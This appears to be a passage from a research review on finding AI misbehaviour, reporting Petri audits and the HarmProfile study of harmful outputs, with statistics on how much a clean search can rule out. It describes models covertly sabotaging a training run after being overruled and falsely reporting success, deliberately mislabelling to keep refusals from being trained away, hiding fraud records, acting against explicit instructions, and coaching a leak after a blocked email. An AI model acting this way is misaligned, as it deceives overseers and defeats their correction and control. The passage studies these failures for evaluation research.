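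In their summary, the researchers suspect that some of these failures come from training on separate datasets, each with its own style. A model could then learn accidental links between, for instance, a language, a format and a kind of answer. If so, later training would have caused the failures, but not by penalising another harm. The experiments used only finished models, so they can't test this.

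### Four failures found with Petri

Agents can do harm over a long series of actions, which a search over single questions would miss. After further training had largely stopped newer Claude models from blackmailing, Lynch and colleagues searched for other serious misconduct by agents. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which one model plays the users, colleagues and software that the model being tested interacts with.

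The researchers imagined a workplace where misconduct would matter, wrote it up as a scenario and ran it with Petri. They then read the transcripts and revised the scenario to explore anything worrying. They found four kinds of failure this way.

The first was covert sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini then planted a file of zeros that disabled the procedure, let the training run finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions.

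The second was help with fraud. A founder who was closing a company asked GPT-5.5 to write to investors and tidy the records. The model explained a shortfall to an investor without mentioning a $35,000 payment to the founder, then removed that payment from the asset file. It refused only when the founder asked for false board minutes. In another run, it went too far in opposing the fraud and warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

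The third was deliberate mislabelling. Lynch and colleagues had models judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the model being judged had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when it was told that the other label would be used this way.

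The fourth was coaching a person to leak information. Claude Opus 4.5, working at a fictional version of Anthropic, found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers dismissed its concerns and the company went ahead. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave a frightened junior colleague the evidence, described ways to leak it and helped word a post to researchers at other companies.

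For three of the scenarios, the researchers ran each model 20 times and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. The table gives the number of runs for some of the models.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Open but unauthorised interference | Tampering with fraud records | Leaking information itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
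| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

(The first two columns are from the same scenario, and the last counts only leaks by the model itself, because no automated judge could reliably recognise the coaching.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials, 11 of them covertly. With only 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for small samples) for covert sabotage is wide, from about 34% to 74%. In 12 trials, Gemini's output included a remark that the scenario might be a test. The model sabotaged the run covertly in 7 of those 12 trials and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

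Lynch and colleagues warn against using the counts to rank models, because they revised the scenarios against some models more than others. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and much of the fraud scenario with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A model with a low count may have a similar weakness that a slightly different scenario would expose. The transcripts for the mislabelling test all involved refusals that Claude models tend to care about, which also makes that comparison unfair to Claude.

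The study doesn't show that misconduct moved from blackmail to these other forms, because it has no results for the same scenarios before the anti-blackmail training. Gemini, the clearest case of sabotage, is Google's model and didn't go through Anthropic's training. The order of discovery isn't evidence of a shift either, since the researchers would have found new failures after blackmail declined even if those failures had always been there.

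Even the decline in blackmail may be partly due to models detecting the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Sorting 80,000 harmful outputs

Evaluators can also collect harmful outputs first and sort them afterwards. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered 80,539 such outputs from 23 models. They had the models act as agents and evaluate harm classifiers, a task that requires examples of the harm. The agents chose their own topics over several rounds and had to avoid repeating earlier ones.

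Each agent worked on a classifier for one subcategory of a taxonomy with 15 categories and 57 subcategories, so the outputs were already sorted by subcategory. Within each subcategory, an algorithm grouped outputs with similar content, and GPT-5.5 combined and named the groups, giving 131 clusters in total. Financial scams, for example, split into groups resembling known types of fraud. No one has to predict these clusters, so they can reveal themes that the taxonomy doesn't list, but only within its 57 subcategories.

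The harms differed from model to model. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines scores from two automated judges, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright violations. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising language. No model's outputs covered more than half of the topics found across all the models, so searching one model is a poor guide to what another can produce.

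More capable models produced a wider range of harmful content (a correlation of 0.55 with general ability). The correlation between ability and harmfulness was weaker (0.35) and not statistically significant. Ma and colleagues suggest that safety training may reduce the severity of harmful content more than it narrows the range. They didn't compare models before and after safety training, so this is speculation. The models also wrote these samples for a classifier, so the results show what a model can write in that setting rather than what ordinary users receive.

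### What can a search rule out?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't tamper with the fraud records in any of its 20 runs. That doesn't mean it never would. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that would still give 20 clean runs at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

This is a one-sided 95% bound. A model that tampers with records in almost 14% of runs could therefore still pass every run. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

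Pooling results across models limits only their average failure rate. Ten of the models in the sabotage scenario showed no covert sabotage in a combined 200 runs, which puts the upper bound on their average rate at about 1.5%. The upper bound for any one of them, based on its own 20 runs, is still 14%. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, that bound rises to about 17%.

A different calculation applies when a search has already found many failures and the evaluator wants to know whether new kinds are still likely. Suppose 100 failures include 12 kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is a new kind is

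$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{100} = 12\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of failures. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts, and statisticians also use it to estimate the chance of finding a new species.

If any of the 12 one-off failures had come last, it would have been new, because its kind does not appear among the other 99. Any of the other 88 would have repeated a kind already found. A failure picked at random from the 100 would therefore have had a 12% chance of being new if it had come last, and the next failure should have about the same chance.

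The estimate doesn't measure how severe the missing kinds are or how many there are. A 12% chance could come from a few moderately common kinds or from thousands of rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If six of the 12 one-off kinds turn out to be versions of kinds already on the list, it drops to 6%, and if the evaluator treats every failure as its own kind, it rises to 100%.

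Software testers use the same method even when they have found no failures. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies it to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. For a language model, an evaluator could sort all the answers into kinds, harmful or not. If 30 of 1,000 answers are each the only one of their kind, the next answer has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. The chance that it reveals a new harm is then at most about 3%, provided that any new harm would count as a new kind of answer.

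Both calculations assume random sampling. For the Good–Turing estimate, *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) requires all draws to be independent and come from the same distribution. A directed search breaks this condition because it uses earlier results to decide where to look next.

The estimate can be too low or too high. Query-category iteration keeps returning to whatever has worked, so the failures it finds may fall into a few kinds, and the estimate would be low even if large areas remain unexplored. A search that has to choose a new topic each time would find many one-off failures, and the estimate would be too high for ordinary use.

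The 20 runs in Lynch and colleagues' scenarios are a partial exception. Repeated runs of a fixed scenario are close to a random sample of what happens in that scenario, so the 14% bound is reasonable there. But because researchers deliberately chose and adjusted the scenario, the bound doesn't apply to fraud in general or to its rate in real workplaces.

Fuzzing has the same problem. As a fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, its chance of finding a particular error increases. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) and propose new estimators to deal with it. *STADS* (2018) found that the usual estimators performed well in a preliminary test with a popular adaptive fuzzer, so estimates can still be accurate despite the bias. It is unclear whether this holds for language models, which have no natural equivalent of a program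 path to count.

A search for harms can look nearly complete to an evaluator while still missing many of them. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash produce more than 5,000 examples of hate directed at protected groups. The number of topics grew quickly at first but levelled off after about 3,000 examples, and later examples mostly recombined old themes. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 suggest 100 topics that the search had not covered, and DeepSeek produced a valid example for every one.

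Evaluators can avoid some of this by separating discovery from measurement. They can use a directed search to find possible harms, then a random sample of realistic questions to measure how common those harms are. Rahn and colleagues' random-sampling baseline could be used for the measurement, since its questions imitate real messages, but measuring a rare harm would still require a great many questions.

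### What every search takes for granted

Each of these searches needs a way to decide what counts as a failure, and Jailbreak-Zero uses the text of Llama Guard's policies. The elections policy covers only factually incorrect information about how elections work. A message that persuades people not to vote without saying anything false may therefore not count as a failure, however many prompts the attack model writes. The three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues checked have the same gap. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results would carry over to a very different set of policies.

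A broader policy depends more on the judge, whose own preferences can affect its labels. Lynch and colleagues tested this by having Petri's auditing model label the target's behaviour at the end of an audit. When they told the model that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train away a refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled the behaviour in all 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. When they reversed the consequence, none of the three models gave a wrong label in 30 runs. A stricter definition of the labels greatly reduced these errors in a separate judging test, although some models then declined to give a label. Using judges from several developers would also help, as long as they don't share the same preference.

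When neither a policy nor a judge covers a harm, someone has to recognise it by reading transcripts. The researchers found the coaching in the leak scenario this way. Each of the model's messages could pass as reasonable on its own, and the model repeatedly told its colleague that she didn't have to act. Its concern about the safety result was also justified. Lynch and colleagues object mainly that the model got around a decision by the company's leadership, but they acknowledge that Claude's constitution is ambiguous in this case. Another reader might have thought the model was helping a worried employee do the right thing, and not listed its behaviour as a harm.
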